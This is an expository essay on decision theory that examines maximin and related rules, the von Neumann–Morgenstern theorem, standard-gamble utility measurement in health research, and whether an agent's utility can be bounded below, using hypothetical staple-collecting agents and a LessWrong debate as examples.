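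Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an example with two possible states. One option has utilities of 0 and 20 in the two states, and the other has 1 and 10. An agent using maximin chooses the second option, since its worst result is 1 and the first option's is 0. Finding each option's worst outcome and comparing those outcomes requires only their ranking, so no strictly increasing rescaling of the utilities changes the choice.

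Some other rules for the same situation need more than a ranking. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best available result in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the example, the option with 0 and 20 falls short by 1 in the first state and by nothing in the second. The option with 1 and 10 falls short by 10 in the second state, so minimax regret favours the option with 0 and 20. Puppe and Schlag point out that the preference reverses if the 10 becomes 19.5, because that option's largest shortfall is then only 0.5. Yet the four outcomes are in the same order as before, so the order alone does not determine what minimax regret recommends.

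In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With equal weights, the options in the example score 10 and 5.5. If we lower the 20 to 10.5, which again keeps the outcomes in the same order, they score 5.25 and 5.5, so the second option wins instead. Maximin is the special case of Hurwicz's rule that puts all the weight on the worst case, and with that weighting, rescaling that keeps the order doesn't change the choice.

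### Why look only at the extremes?

Hurwicz argued for judging an option only by its worst case, or by its worst and best cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* presents a simplified version of his argument. In this version, preferences between options must be transitive, and an option that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. It must not matter which states have which utilities (Permutation Invariance). And if each of two options has the same utility in one state as in another, merging those two states must not affect how the options compare.

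Suppose one option has utilities (0, 0, 20) across three states, and another has (20, 20, 0). Each option has the same utility in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 20) and (20, 0). These tie because they differ only in which state has which utility, so the original options tie too. Rearranging the second shows that (0, 0, 20) ties with (0, 20, 20). A third option, (0, 5, 20), is at least as good as (0, 0, 20) in every state and no better than (0, 20, 20) in any. Since those two tie, it ties with both, so the middle value makes no difference.

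The post's author finds the conclusion too restrictive and observes that the conditions nearly contradict one another. Suppose we add the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in one state and no worse in the others. Then (0, 20, 20) is better than (0, 0, 20), but we have just shown that they tie. Anyone who finds the added principle obvious has a reason to reject one of Hurwicz's conditions, and the merging condition is a natural candidate. It lets us treat two states as one, no matter how much more likely the pair is than either state alone. That is reasonable only for someone who has no idea how likely any of the states are.

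Getting from Hurwicz's conclusion to maximin also requires showing that the best case does not matter. Puppe and Schlag outline a proof by John Milnor whose last step uses Convexity, the assumption that if two options tie, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either. One can see its effect by starting with an option that has utility 1 in one of n states and 0 in the rest, where n is 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two. Merging the states with utility 0 shows that this option compares with sure things just as (0, 1) does. Randomising evenly over all n versions of the option, each with the 1 in a different state, gives an expected utility of 1/n in every state. By repeated use of Convexity, this is at least as good as the original option. So a sure 1/n is at least as good as (0, 1), however large n is. If preferences do not jump in the limit, a sure 0 is also at least as good as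 (0, 1), which means the chance of getting 1 adds no value.

This argument relies on averaging utilities, so it requires cardinal utility, even though maximin, the rule it supports, does not. An ordinal theorist can state and apply maximin but needs another reason to follow it.

According to Puppe and Schlag, the usual objection to maximin is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, no matter how low they are. In their example, the only possible utilities are 0 and 1 in the bad state and 10, 20 and 25 in the good state, so maximin always ignores the good state. They show that a rule that ignores the *bad* state, and compares options by their minimum in the good state alone, also satisfies all of Milnor's assumptions. With a further condition about mixing options with a common risk, maximin is the only rule left, provided that the ranges of utility overlap, so that the best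 possible outcome in any one state is better than the worst possible outcome in any other. An argument from these assumptions for always preparing for the worst therefore fails when some states are worse than others whatever one does, which is when people most often give that advice.

### Options that have no worst outcome

Puppe and Schlag assume finitely many states, with finitely many possible outcomes in each. When they apply their results to a firm that does not know its rival's price, they allow only prices of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to keep the number of states finite. With finitely many outcomes, every option has a worst outcome, so maximin always gives an answer.

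The staple-maximiser can often use maximin even without that assumption. If debts are impossible, every option leads to 0 or more staples, and any collection of such numbers has a smallest member. Suppose one box contains an even number of staples and another contains an odd number, and the staple-maximiser knows nothing else about them. The even box might be empty, but the odd box must contain at least one staple, so the staple-maximiser should choose the odd box.

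The staple-minimiser cannot use maximin here, because maximin compares the worst outcome of each box and neither box has one. The worst outcome would be the largest number of staples that the box might contain, but there is no largest even or odd number. For any number of staples possible in one box, a larger number is possible in the other.

Choosing by the worst case can fail to give an answer even when there is a worst outcome overall. An agent that wants staples to last as long as possible might have an option on which a staple lasts for some positive length of time, which could be arbitrarily short. The worst outcome overall is that there is never a staple, but this option cannot lead to that, and it has no worst outcome of its own because a shorter time is always possible.

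A theorist might try to repair maximin by comparing infima, since any set of utilities with a lower bound has an infimum. Suppose the staple-minimiser must choose between two options. Option A might lead to any finite number of staples. Option B might lead to any finite number or to infinitely many. Let n staples have a utility of 1/(n + 1), and infinitely many a utility of 0. Both options then have an infimum of 0, so they tie. If infinitely many staples instead have a utility of −1, and the other utilities stay the same, the infimum for B is −1 and the rule favours A. The agent ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases. Comparing infima is therefore not a purely ordinal rule, and an ordinal theorist who uses it will get recommendations that depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

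The infimum does not distinguish between approaching a utility level and reaching it. If infinitely many staples have a utility of 0, both options have an infimum of 0, even though option A's outcomes only get arbitrarily close to 0 and option B can have an outcome at 0. Giving the infinite outcome a utility of −1 puts a gap between it and the finite outcomes, so B's infimum becomes −1 while A's stays at 0.

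### An ordinal replacement

The ranking alone is enough to separate A from B. Option B has an outcome, infinitely many staples, that is worse than every outcome of A. So we can say that option X beats option Y if some outcome of Y is worse than every outcome of X, and that two options tie if neither beats the other.

On this rule, one option is at least as good as another if, for each outcome of the first, the second has an outcome that is no better. The rule agrees with maximin when both options have worst outcomes, and its ranking of options is complete and transitive. To see that it is transitive, suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C. For each outcome of A, B has an outcome that is no better, and C has an outcome no better than that one, so A is at least as good as C.

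The rule never contradicts a comparison of infima, though it sometimes breaks a tie. Suppose A has a higher infimum than B in some numbering. Then B has an outcome whose utility is below A's infimum, so that outcome is worse than every outcome of A, and A also wins on the ordinal rule. Conversely, suppose B has an outcome b that is worse than every outcome of A. The theorist can subtract 1 from the utility of b and of everything no better than b. This preserves the order and either makes A's infimum higher than B's or leaves B with no finite infimum. So A beats B exactly when the comparison of infima favours A in at least one permissible numbering.

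A numbering can produce a false tie only if A has no worst outcome and all the outcomes of B that are worse than everything in A tie with one another. If A has a worst outcome, that outcome is better than b, so every numbering favours A. Every numbering also favours A if B has an outcome worse than b. The example works because the options with finitely many and infinitely many staples meet both conditions.

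The staple-minimiser now prefers an option that can lead to at most 5 staples to one that can lead to 6, and so on for every finite maximum. It prefers any option with a finite maximum to option A, which has no maximum, and prefers A to any option that might lead to infinitely many staples. A has this place in the order even though no single outcome is worse than every finite number of staples but better than infinitely many.

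Under this rule, the even box and the odd box tie for the staple-minimiser, because neither has an outcome worse than every possible outcome of the other. A box that contains some multiple of a billion staples ties with both. Maximin already compares options only by how bad things can get, and the three boxes are equal on that measure because each could contain more staples than any given number. Many people will still find these ties careless.

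A harder problem arises when the agent knows how the contents of the boxes are connected. Suppose somebody picks a secret number k from 0, 1, 2, ... and puts 2k staples in the even box and 2k + 1 in the odd box. The even box has fewer staples whatever k is, so the staple-minimiser should take it. But the boxes still tie under the ordinal rule, and also when we compare infima with utilities of 1/(n + 1). If the even box contains 2k + 2 staples instead, the odd box is better whatever k is, but the boxes again tie under both rules.

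Puppe and Schlag call the principle behind the clear choice Domination: if one option is better than another in every state, it is the better option. Maximin satisfies Domination when there are finitely many states. The better option has its worst result in some state, and the other option does even worse in that state, so the other option's worst result is lower. This argument fails with infinitely many states, because there may be no state in which an option has its worst result.

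No revision of the rule would preserve everything Hurwicz wanted. Suppose again that the staple-maximiser can have unlimited debts, and that the secret number k can be any whole number, positive, negative or zero. One option leaves the agent with net holdings of k staples, and another leaves it with k + 1. The second is better in every state, so by Domination it is better. But each option leads to every whole number in exactly one state, so the options differ only in which state has which result, and by Permutation Invariance they tie. With finitely many states the two principles never conflict in this way, because rearranging a finite list cannot raise every number on it.

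Permutation Invariance is the easier principle to give up here. It reflects the idea that an agent with no probabilities should care only about which results are possible. But an agent that knows both boxes depend on the same k knows more than which results are possible, and can use this to compare the boxes state by state. If it knows only that one box holds an even number of staples and the other an odd number, it has no states to match up, so a tie is reasonable for an agent that judges options only by how bad they could be.

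## How choices between lotteries give a lower bound meaning

Suppose a staple-minimiser is about to receive one staple and is offered a gamble instead. If it accepts, it will probably receive no staples, which it prefers, but it may receive n staples. As n grows, the largest risk the agent accepts might shrink towards zero, in which case its utility is unbounded below. Or there might be some nonzero risk small enough that it would take the gamble however large n is, in which case its utility has a finite lower bound. Two staple-minimisers could differ in this way while ranking every number of staples in the same order.

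### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, ordinalism seriously threatened the idea that rational agents maximise expected utility, because nobody can maximise the average of a quantity that does not exist. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about its utilities than just how it ranks the outcomes. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

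Their theorem starts from a preference ranking, but one that ranks simple lotteries as well as outcomes. An outcome counts as a lottery that gives it a probability of 1. To mix two lotteries, run one of them with some probability and the other one otherwise. The agent cares only about the final probabilities, so a coin toss between two lotteries is just another lottery. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) states the theorem with four axioms. Completeness and Transitivity are the same conditions as for a ranking of outcomes, now applied to lotteries. The other two are new:

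- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when mixing A with C is at least as good as mixing B with C in the same proportions, whatever C is, as long as A and B keep some of the probability.

Suppose a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and a coin toss will send her to Cardiff if it lands heads. Independence implies that she should prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam as the prize for tails, since heads brings the same result either way. People's choices sometimes violate this axiom. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary benefit. People accept a small chance even of death when they cross a busy road to reach a better café.

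An agent that satisfies the axioms has a utility function u on outcomes such that it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. *Measure of Morality* (2025), a mathematical treatment of egalitarian ethics, gives a version of the theorem in which the theorist can choose only the zero and the unit of u, so the utility is cardinal.

Earlier, the traveller had utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, and the cardinal theorist had to explain why the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok was three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The explanation is that the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Cubing the utilities lowers Bangkok to 27/64 but leaves the lottery's expected utility at 3/4, which would wrongly imply that she prefers the lottery.

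The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways of reading such theorems. One can take utility as basic and use it to determine what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive utility from them. On the second reading, the theorem derives cardinal utility from a ranking of lotteries alone. A ranking of outcomes was not enough for this, but a ranking of lotteries is, because it contains many more comparisons.

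The axioms do not require utility to be bounded. An agent can assign any real numbers to outcomes, bounded or not, and rank simple lotteries by expected utility. Each expectation is a finite number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. As probability shifts from C to A, the expectation passes through every value between C's and A's, so Continuity holds. Mixing A and B with the same C adds the same amount to both expectations, so Independence holds too. A staple-minimiser therefore satisfies all four axioms whether its utility for n staples is −n or 1/(n + 1). This proof requires each lottery to have finitely many outcomes, so infinite lotteries need separate treatment.

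### The standard gamble

The usual way to find an agent's utilities is to compare each outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. This method sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. For any outcome x in between, u(x) is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, because that gamble has an expected utility of p.

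To see why these numbers rank lotteries correctly, suppose the traveller faces an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. She is indifferent between Bangkok and the gamble that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4, so by Independence she can substitute that gamble for Bangkok. She now has a 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam. Any lottery over the three cities reduces in the same way to a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers lotteries for which it is higher.

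Health researchers use this method to put numbers on illnesses. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the conventional form, in which a respondent compares a health state with a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* also used a gamble between the patient's own most and least preferred results of breast reconstruction. An interviewer might offer a choice between a good reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient took the gamble, the interviewer lowered the chance of an excellent result to 90%, and kept lowering it until she chose the certain result.

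The method assumes that there is a best and a worst outcome. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes this assumption in its continuity axiom, which says that every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The textbook allows only finitely many outcomes, so both exist. This kind of standard gamble could never show that an agent's utility was unbounded, because every utility it produces is a probability and so lies between 0 and 1.

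### Measuring utility without a best or worst outcome

The two outcomes at 0 and 1 need not be the extremes. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* reports utilities on a scale with death at 0 and the best state at 1, but calculates them with death at 0 and the next-worst state at 1 because some respondents were very averse to risk. With the best state at 1, all these respondents' utilities except that of death would be so close to 1 that rounding could make different states look equal.

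Let a and b be any two outcomes such that the agent prefers b to a, and let u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. Every other outcome x falls into one of three cases.

- If x ranks between a and b, the agent is indifferent between x and some gamble that gives b with probability p and a otherwise. Then u(x) = p.
- If x is better than b, the agent is indifferent between b and some gamble that gives x with probability p and a otherwise. Then 1 = p × u(x), so u(x) = 1/p.
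- If x is worse than a, the agent is indifferent between a and some gamble that gives x with probability p and b otherwise. Then 0 = p × u(x) + (1 − p), so u(x) = −(1 − p)/p.

Continuity guarantees that p exists, and Independence guarantees that it is unique, because raising the chance of the worse outcome always makes the gamble worse.

The last case measures how bad an outcome is by the largest risk of it that an agent would accept for a fixed improvement. If that risk is 1/2, x has a utility of −1. If it is 1/100, the utility is −99, and if it is one in a million, the utility is −999,999. For the traveller, let Bangkok be a and Cardiff be b. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and otherwise Cardiff, so Amsterdam now has a utility of −(3/4)/(1/4), or −3. Multiplying her old utilities by 4 and subtracting 3 gives the same result.

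Health researchers need this version for states that people consider worse than death. *Analysis of SF-6D Health State Utility Scores* describes interviews about a state called "the pits". A respondent who considered it worse than death chose between certain death and a gamble that led either to the best health or to the pits. If death is 0, the best health is 1, and p is the probability of the pits at which she found the two options equally good, then the pits has a utility of −(1 − p)/p. This could be extremely low, so the researchers set a lower limit of −1.

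*The QALY is ableist*, which criticises the use of such scores in health economics, calls limits of −1 rather arbitrary. Researchers impose them because a few very low values can have a large effect on the average. By the formula, a respondent has a utility of −1 for the pits if she would accept at most a 50% risk of it, with best health otherwise, to avoid certain death. If she would accept at most a 1% risk, her utility is −99, and raising it to −1 treats her as willing to accept fifty times the risk she actually would. The article also states that negative utilities can in theory reach minus infinity, but no respondent who satisfies Continuity could give such an answer, because she would have to prefer death to even the smallest risk of the state.

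A similar limit appears when researchers trade years of life instead of probabilities. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, respondents compared immediate death with 10 − x years in a bad state followed by x years in full health. When a respondent judged the two equally good, the state got a score of −x/(10 − x). Answers came in steps of three months, so x could be at most 9.75 and the lowest possible score was −39. The researchers then replaced each negative score v with v/(1 − v), which equals −x/10 and cannot be lower than −0.975. Like arctan, this transformation maps the scores into a bounded range without changing their order. But it turns −1 and −39 into −0.5 and −0.975, so a state that was thirty-nine times as far below death as another is now less than twice as far below. The bound of −39 comes from the three-month steps, and the bound of −0.975 comes from those steps and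 the transformation, so neither is a limit on how bad the respondents thought a state could be.

### The risk threshold

With u(a) still set at 0 and u(b) at 1, let "accepting" a gamble mean preferring it to having a for certain. A gamble that gives x with probability p and b otherwise has an expected utility of p × u(x) + (1 − p). The agent accepts it when u(x) is above −(1 − p)/p, refuses it when u(x) is below that threshold, and is indifferent when they are equal. The threshold falls as the risk p gets smaller.

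Suppose the agent's utilities have a finite infimum, −B. If p is less than 1/(1 + B), then 1/p is greater than 1 + B, so (1 − p)/p is greater than B and the critical number is below −B. Every outcome then has a utility above the critical number, so the agent accepts the gamble however bad x is. If p is greater than 1/(1 + B), the critical number is above −B. Since −B is the greatest lower bound, some outcome has a utility below the critical number, and the agent refuses the gamble when x is that outcome. The probability 1/(1 + B) is the agent's risk threshold for improving from a to b.

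If utility is unbounded below, there is no such probability. For every positive p, some outcome has a utility below −(1 − p)/p, and the agent refuses to accept a risk of p that it will occur. An agent has a positive risk threshold exactly when its utility is bounded below.

Whether some outcome attains the infimum makes a difference only at the threshold, p = 1/(1 + B), where the critical number is −B. There, an agent with a worst outcome is indifferent about the gamble when x is that outcome, while an agent with an unattained infimum accepts for every x, because every utility is above −B. Below the threshold, both agents accept for every x, and above it both refuse for some x. Someone who knew only whether an agent would accept for every x at each of the other probabilities could not tell whether the agent had a worst outcome.

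The size of the threshold depends on the improvement on offer. If B is 99, the agent will accept any risk below 1/100 to improve from utility 0 to utility 1. For an outcome c with utility 2, the threshold is 2/101. In general, for an infimum of m, it is

(u(b) − u(a)) / (u(b) − m).

Adding a constant to every utility, including m, leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every utility by a positive number scales both differences equally. The threshold is a ratio of these differences, so it does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. An agent has a positive threshold for every improvement if m is finite and for none if there is no finite infimum, though the size of the threshold varies between improvements.

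An ordinal theorist could still object that bounded numbers can rank lotteries too. Applying arctan to the expected utility of each lottery gives numbers that rank every lottery correctly and are bounded, even if u is not. However, the number for a lottery is no longer the average of the numbers for its outcomes. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* on the History of Economic Thought Website first constructs a utility function on lotteries, and introduces averaging only afterward, when it proves that the function is an expectation of utilities for outcomes. An ordinal theorist might accept the ranking and see no reason to require an expectation.

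The risk threshold is a good answer to this because the statement "There is a positive probability p such that the agent prefers the gamble to a for every x" is about preferences and does not mention utility. Applying arctan to the numbers for lotteries does not change which lotteries the agent prefers, so it does not change whether the statement is true. The two kinds of agent still choose differently, whichever numbers the ordinal theorist uses.

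The link between thresholds and bounded utility depends on the axioms. An agent that treated every probability below one in a million as zero would have a positive threshold even if its utilities had no lower bound. But it would violate Independence, because mixing in a tiny chance of a worse outcome should make a lottery worse, and for this agent it makes no difference. This doesn't settle whether ignoring small risks can be reasonable.

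### Two staple-minimisers

The two utility functions that served equally well for the staple-minimiser, 1/(n + 1) and −n, describe different agents once choices include lotteries. On a common scale where one staple has utility 0 and no staples has utility 1, the first function becomes 2/(n + 1) − 1, which approaches −1 without reaching it. The second becomes 1 − n, which has no lower bound. Each agent can keep one staple or accept a gamble that gives n staples with probability p and none otherwise.

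For the bounded agent, B is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. If p is 0.6, the critical number is −0.4/0.6, or −2/3. Five staples have a utility of 2/6 − 1, which is also −2/3, so the agent is indifferent at five and refuses once n reaches 6. At a risk of exactly 1/2, the gamble has an expected utility of 1/(n + 1), which is positive for every n, so the agent accepts it however many staples are at stake.

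The agent with utility 1 − n refuses the gamble whenever n is greater than 1/p, that is, whenever the expected number of staples is above one. At p = 0.01, it is indifferent about a pile of 100 and refuses any larger pile. If the risk drops to one in a million, it still refuses a pile of a million and one staples.

| Risk p of receiving n staples | Utility 2/(n + 1) − 1: refuses when n is | Utility 1 − n: refuses when n is |
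|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 6 or more | 2 or more |
| 0.51 | 51 or more | 2 or more |
| 0.5 | never | 3 or more |
| 0.1 | never | 11 or more |
| 0.01 | never | 101 or more |

At a risk of 0.9 nothing distinguishes the agents. At 0.1, an offer with 11 staples is enough.

Choices between lotteries also determine how bad an infinite pile of staples is. When only the ranking mattered, a theorist who gave n staples a utility of 1/(n + 1) could give infinitely many staples a utility of 0, −1 or −1000. On the new scale these utilities become −1, −3 and −2001, with thresholds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2002. They now describe three different agents, and an observer can tell them apart by asking for the largest risk of an infinite pile each would accept for a chance to get rid of its one staple.

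The agent with utility 1 − n violates an axiom if it ranks an infinite pile below all the finite ones. Otherwise, the theorem would require the infinite pile's utility to be a real number lower than every value of 1 − n, and no such number exists.

### A stronger kind of continuity

Some theorists want preferences over lotteries to satisfy stronger conditions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity, and these conditions can rule out unbounded utility. In one series of gambles, the kth gamble gives a 1/k chance of 2k staples and otherwise no staples. For the agent with utility 1 − n, each gamble has the same expected utility as two staples for certain, so the agent prefers one staple to every gamble in the series. As k grows, however, the probability of no staples approaches 1, and the agent prefers no staples to one, so its preference reverses in the limit.

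A condition that forbids such reversals makes utility bounded below, because any utility function that is unbounded below allows a similar series. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) treats a closely related result as a serious problem. Economists often want u to be continuous, so that similar outcomes have similar utilities, but a natural-looking condition on preferences that makes u continuous also makes it bounded.

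Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom permits the reversal because it concerns mixtures of two fixed lotteries, whereas here the pile grows as its probability shrinks. An agent with unbounded utility can reasonably object that the stronger condition counts two lotteries as close whenever their probabilities are close, however bad the unlikely outcomes are, and that nobody would accept this unless they already thought badness had a limit.

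An agent with incomplete preferences may be neither bounded below nor unbounded below in the ordinary sense. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, gives conditions under which an agent has a set of utility functions and considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Under certain continuity requirements, the set can contain only bounded functions. Without them, it could contain both 2/(n + 1) − 1 and 1 − n. Offered a 1% risk of a thousand staples, an agent with these two functions would have no preference between the gamble and its one staple, since the functions rank the two options in opposite orders. At risks of 1/2 or less it would never prefer to keep the staple, but there would be no positive risk at which it preferred the gamble for every n.

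### Comparing differences in preference

Cardinal utility can also come from comparing the strength of preferences, without lotteries. Fishburn devotes a chapter to agents that can say whether they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D, which is close to Pareto's question about ranking changes. If a staple-minimiser considers each extra staple exactly as bad as the last, its utility on this basis is 1 − n, up to the choice of zero and unit, and is unbounded below. The same agent might choose between lotteries using the utility function 2/(n + 1) − 1, which is bounded below. *Expected utility* (2002) describes the dispute over whether these are two measures of one thing. Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older notion of utility without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty meaningless. Maurice Allais took the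 other side. If both notions make sense, anyone who claims that utility is bounded has to specify whether they mean the strength of preferences or the risks an agent will take.

### What finitely many choices can show

An observer sees only finitely many choices, and these always fit both bounded and unbounded utility functions. Suppose an observer has watched an agent with utility 1 − n for n staples choose between thousands of lotteries, none involving more than 1000 staples. A second agent with the same utilities up to 1000 staples, but a utility of −1000 + 2^(1000 − n) for larger numbers, would have made the same choices. Its utility approaches −1000 without reaching it, so it has a risk threshold of 1/1001. Conversely, if the observed choices fit a bounded function, they also fit an unbounded function that matches it up to 1000 staples and then falls by 1 with each further staple.

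The difference between bounded and unbounded utility is meaningful even though finitely many choices cannot establish which kind an agent has. If that limit made a claim meaningless, every general claim would be meaningless. Finitely many choices also cannot establish that an agent always prefers fewer staples, that its preferences are transitive, or that it has no worst outcome, just as finitely many experiments cannot establish that all copper conducts electricity. Ordinal utility has a different problem. Even someone who knew how the agent ranked all of the infinitely many pairs of outcomes could not tell whether its utility was bounded, because both descriptions fit the complete ranking. Knowing how the agent ranked every pair of simple lotteries would settle the question.

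A few choices can also be good evidence about particular limits. If an agent refuses a 1% risk of some pile, its threshold is at most 1/100 and, if it has a finite B, B is at least 99. One refusal can therefore refute the claim that the threshold is 1/50. But no single choice can settle whether the agent has any positive threshold, since the threshold might be lower than any risk tested so far, and an agent that has accepted every pile so far might refuse a bigger one.

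Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers her subject, Bob, a growing series of choices between two alternatives. At any stage, many preferences fit Bob's answers. These preferences converge on a single one if Alice's questions eventually come close to every alternative, she considers only preferences without wide areas of indifference, and some technical conditions hold. Alice will then eventually expose a false hypothesis about what Bob prefers. In a second version of the model, Bob can make mistakes, as long as he is more likely to choose what he prefers than what he does not. A single refusal might then be a mistake, but a large enough experiment still recovers his preferences.

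Chambers and colleagues allow only finitely many prizes when they apply their results to expected utility, so every utility function is bounded. The results would not automatically extend to infinitely many outcomes. One condition is that the class of preferences Alice considers must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any converging series of its members. Bounded utility functions do not form a closed class. Suppose that for each k = 1, 2, 3, ..., a function equals 1 − n up to k staples and then levels off towards −k. Every function in this series is bounded, but as k grows, any given comparison between simple lotteries eventually comes out as it does for 1 − n, which is unbounded.

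Even if Bob's utility were unbounded, Alice could always find a bounded function that fit the answers he had given so far. But she could keep track of the smallest B that his refusals allowed. If his utility were unbounded, well-chosen questions would push that number up without limit, whereas if it were bounded and he made no mistakes, the number would never rise above his true B.

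## Whether a lower bound needs an outcome that can be described

If a staple-minimiser assigns utility 1/(n + 1) to a pile of n staples, its utility has an infimum of 0, but no pile has a utility of 0. Some people doubt that calling 0 the limit means anything if nobody can say what an outcome with a utility of 0 would be.

On one view, which we can call the description view, a lower bound on utility is meaningful only if someone can describe an outcome at that bound. The view has some basis in practice, because people usually explain a scale by describing its fixed points. The Celsius scale has melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 100, and health researchers put death at 0 and perfect health at 1. Respondents could not answer the researchers' questions without knowing what 0 stood for.

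The alternative is to treat a bound as a fact about the whole set of outcomes. Calling 0 the infimum of the staple-minimiser's utilities means only that no pile has a utility below 0 and that, for any positive number, some pile has a utility below that number. Both claims are about ordinary piles, so checking them doesn't require imagining a pile with utility 0.

The infimum always exists when there is a lower bound because the real numbers have no gaps. Suppose an agent's utilities are all the positive fractions whose squares are greater than 2, such as 1.5, 1.42 and 1.415. Their infimum is the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. If a theorist allowed only fractions as utilities, there would be many lower bounds, including 1 and 1.4, but no greatest one. So whether there is a greatest lower bound can depend on the number system, even when the utilities all stay above 1.

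### Chantiel and conchis on measuring satisfaction

*A system of infinite ethics*, a post by Chantiel on the forum LessWrong, relies on a bounded measure of satisfaction, so that expected satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 even in an infinite universe. Chantiel measures satisfaction by imagining that someone tells an agent everything significant about the universe, perhaps gives it unlimited time and computing power to think, and then asks how satisfied it is overall with that universe and its own place in it. This procedure doesn't explain why the answers should be bounded.

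A commenter called conchis objected to the limit on moral grounds, and Chantiel replied with a more exact definition of satisfaction. The agent is shown descriptions of finitely many situations it could end up in and picks the worst and the best. The worst gets a satisfaction of 0, the best gets 1, and a standard gamble between the two determines the score of any other situation. Chantiel concluded that satisfaction was bounded by definition.

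Conchis answered that the method fails if someone can imagine a situation worse than the worst one described, for instance by adding another fifty years of torture. The agent would then have to give the new situation a negative score, or give it 0 and change the other scores.

Chantiel suggested taking the limit of the agent's preferences as the number of described situations grows, if that limit exists. To try this on two staple-minimisers, suppose the descriptions cover every pile from no staples up to some maximum, and each agent scores the outcome of having one staple.

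| Largest pile described | Score of one staple if utility is 1/(n + 1) | Score of one staple if utility is 1 − n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 1000 | 0.4995 | 0.999 |

The scores in the middle column approach 0.5. In general, this agent's score for n staples approaches 1/(n + 1), so Chantiel's method recovers its utility function. The scores in the last column, for the agent with unbounded utility, approach 1. If the largest pile has N staples, this agent's score for n staples is 1 − n/N, which approaches 1 for any fixed n as N grows. In the limit, a million staples would score the same as none, although the agent much prefers none.

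The scores may also have no limit as the list of descriptions grows. Suppose an agent's utility is its net holdings of staples, and it can owe any number of them. If the descriptions run from −N to N, a net holding of zero scores 1/2, and if they run from −N to 9N, it scores 1/10. A theorist who extends the list by alternating between these ranges will get scores that keep moving between 1/2 and 1/10.

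For cases without a limit, Chantiel proposed asking the agent about infinitely many situations at once and requiring only that the satisfactions have a greatest lower bound of 0 and a least upper bound of 1. Each situation in an endless series could then be worse than the last without any falling below 0. Conchis granted that this was consistent for someone who identifies welfare with preferences, but thought it looked more like a rescaling of some underlying measure of satisfaction than a plausible definition of satisfaction.

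### When the charge of rescaling is right

If we know only how an agent ranks outcomes, conchis is right. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, we can shift and rescale any bounded utility function for its ranking so that the greatest lower bound is 0 and the least upper bound is 1. Chantiel's requirement would not determine the scores, because 1/(n + 1) and its square both meet it, but the first gives one staple a score of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4.

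However, Chantiel's definition asks for the probabilities at which the agent is indifferent, and these are not part of a ranking of outcomes. For an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, choices between lotteries determine its utility function u except for the zero and the unit. If u has an infimum m and a least upper bound M, setting them to 0 and 1 settles both, and the satisfaction of an outcome x is

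(u(x) − m) / (M − m).

Replacing u with this function changes only the zero and the unit.

No such function exists for the agent with utility 1 − n, because multiplying 1 − n by a positive number and adding a constant always leaves it unbounded below. Using 1/(n + 1) instead would keep the utilities between 0 and 1, but that function represents an agent that makes different choices between lotteries.

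Chantiel therefore cannot make satisfaction bounded by definition. The definition gives a usable score only for agents whose preferences between lotteries are already bounded. Conchis also doubted that boundedness was up to the theorist, and suggested that it might be an empirical question. Once lotteries fix the scale, whether utility is bounded does depend on the agent's preferences.

The missing worst outcome causes only a minor practical difficulty. Nobody can offer the bounded agent a gamble that includes an outcome with satisfaction 0, but they can offer gambles between no staples and larger and larger piles, as in the table. Someone can describe every pile in these gambles, and the agent's choices together locate the limit of 0, even though no pile reaches it.

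Conchis saw an advantage in this kind of scale because it gives each agent a single set of numbers and so allows comparisons between agents. But the lotteries do not show that these comparisons are correct, because each agent's choices reveal only how that agent ranks their own lotteries. A person whose worst prospect is years of pain and an agent whose worst prospect is an untidy desk would both have a lower limit of 0, and their choices provide no reason to think that the two zeros are equally bad.

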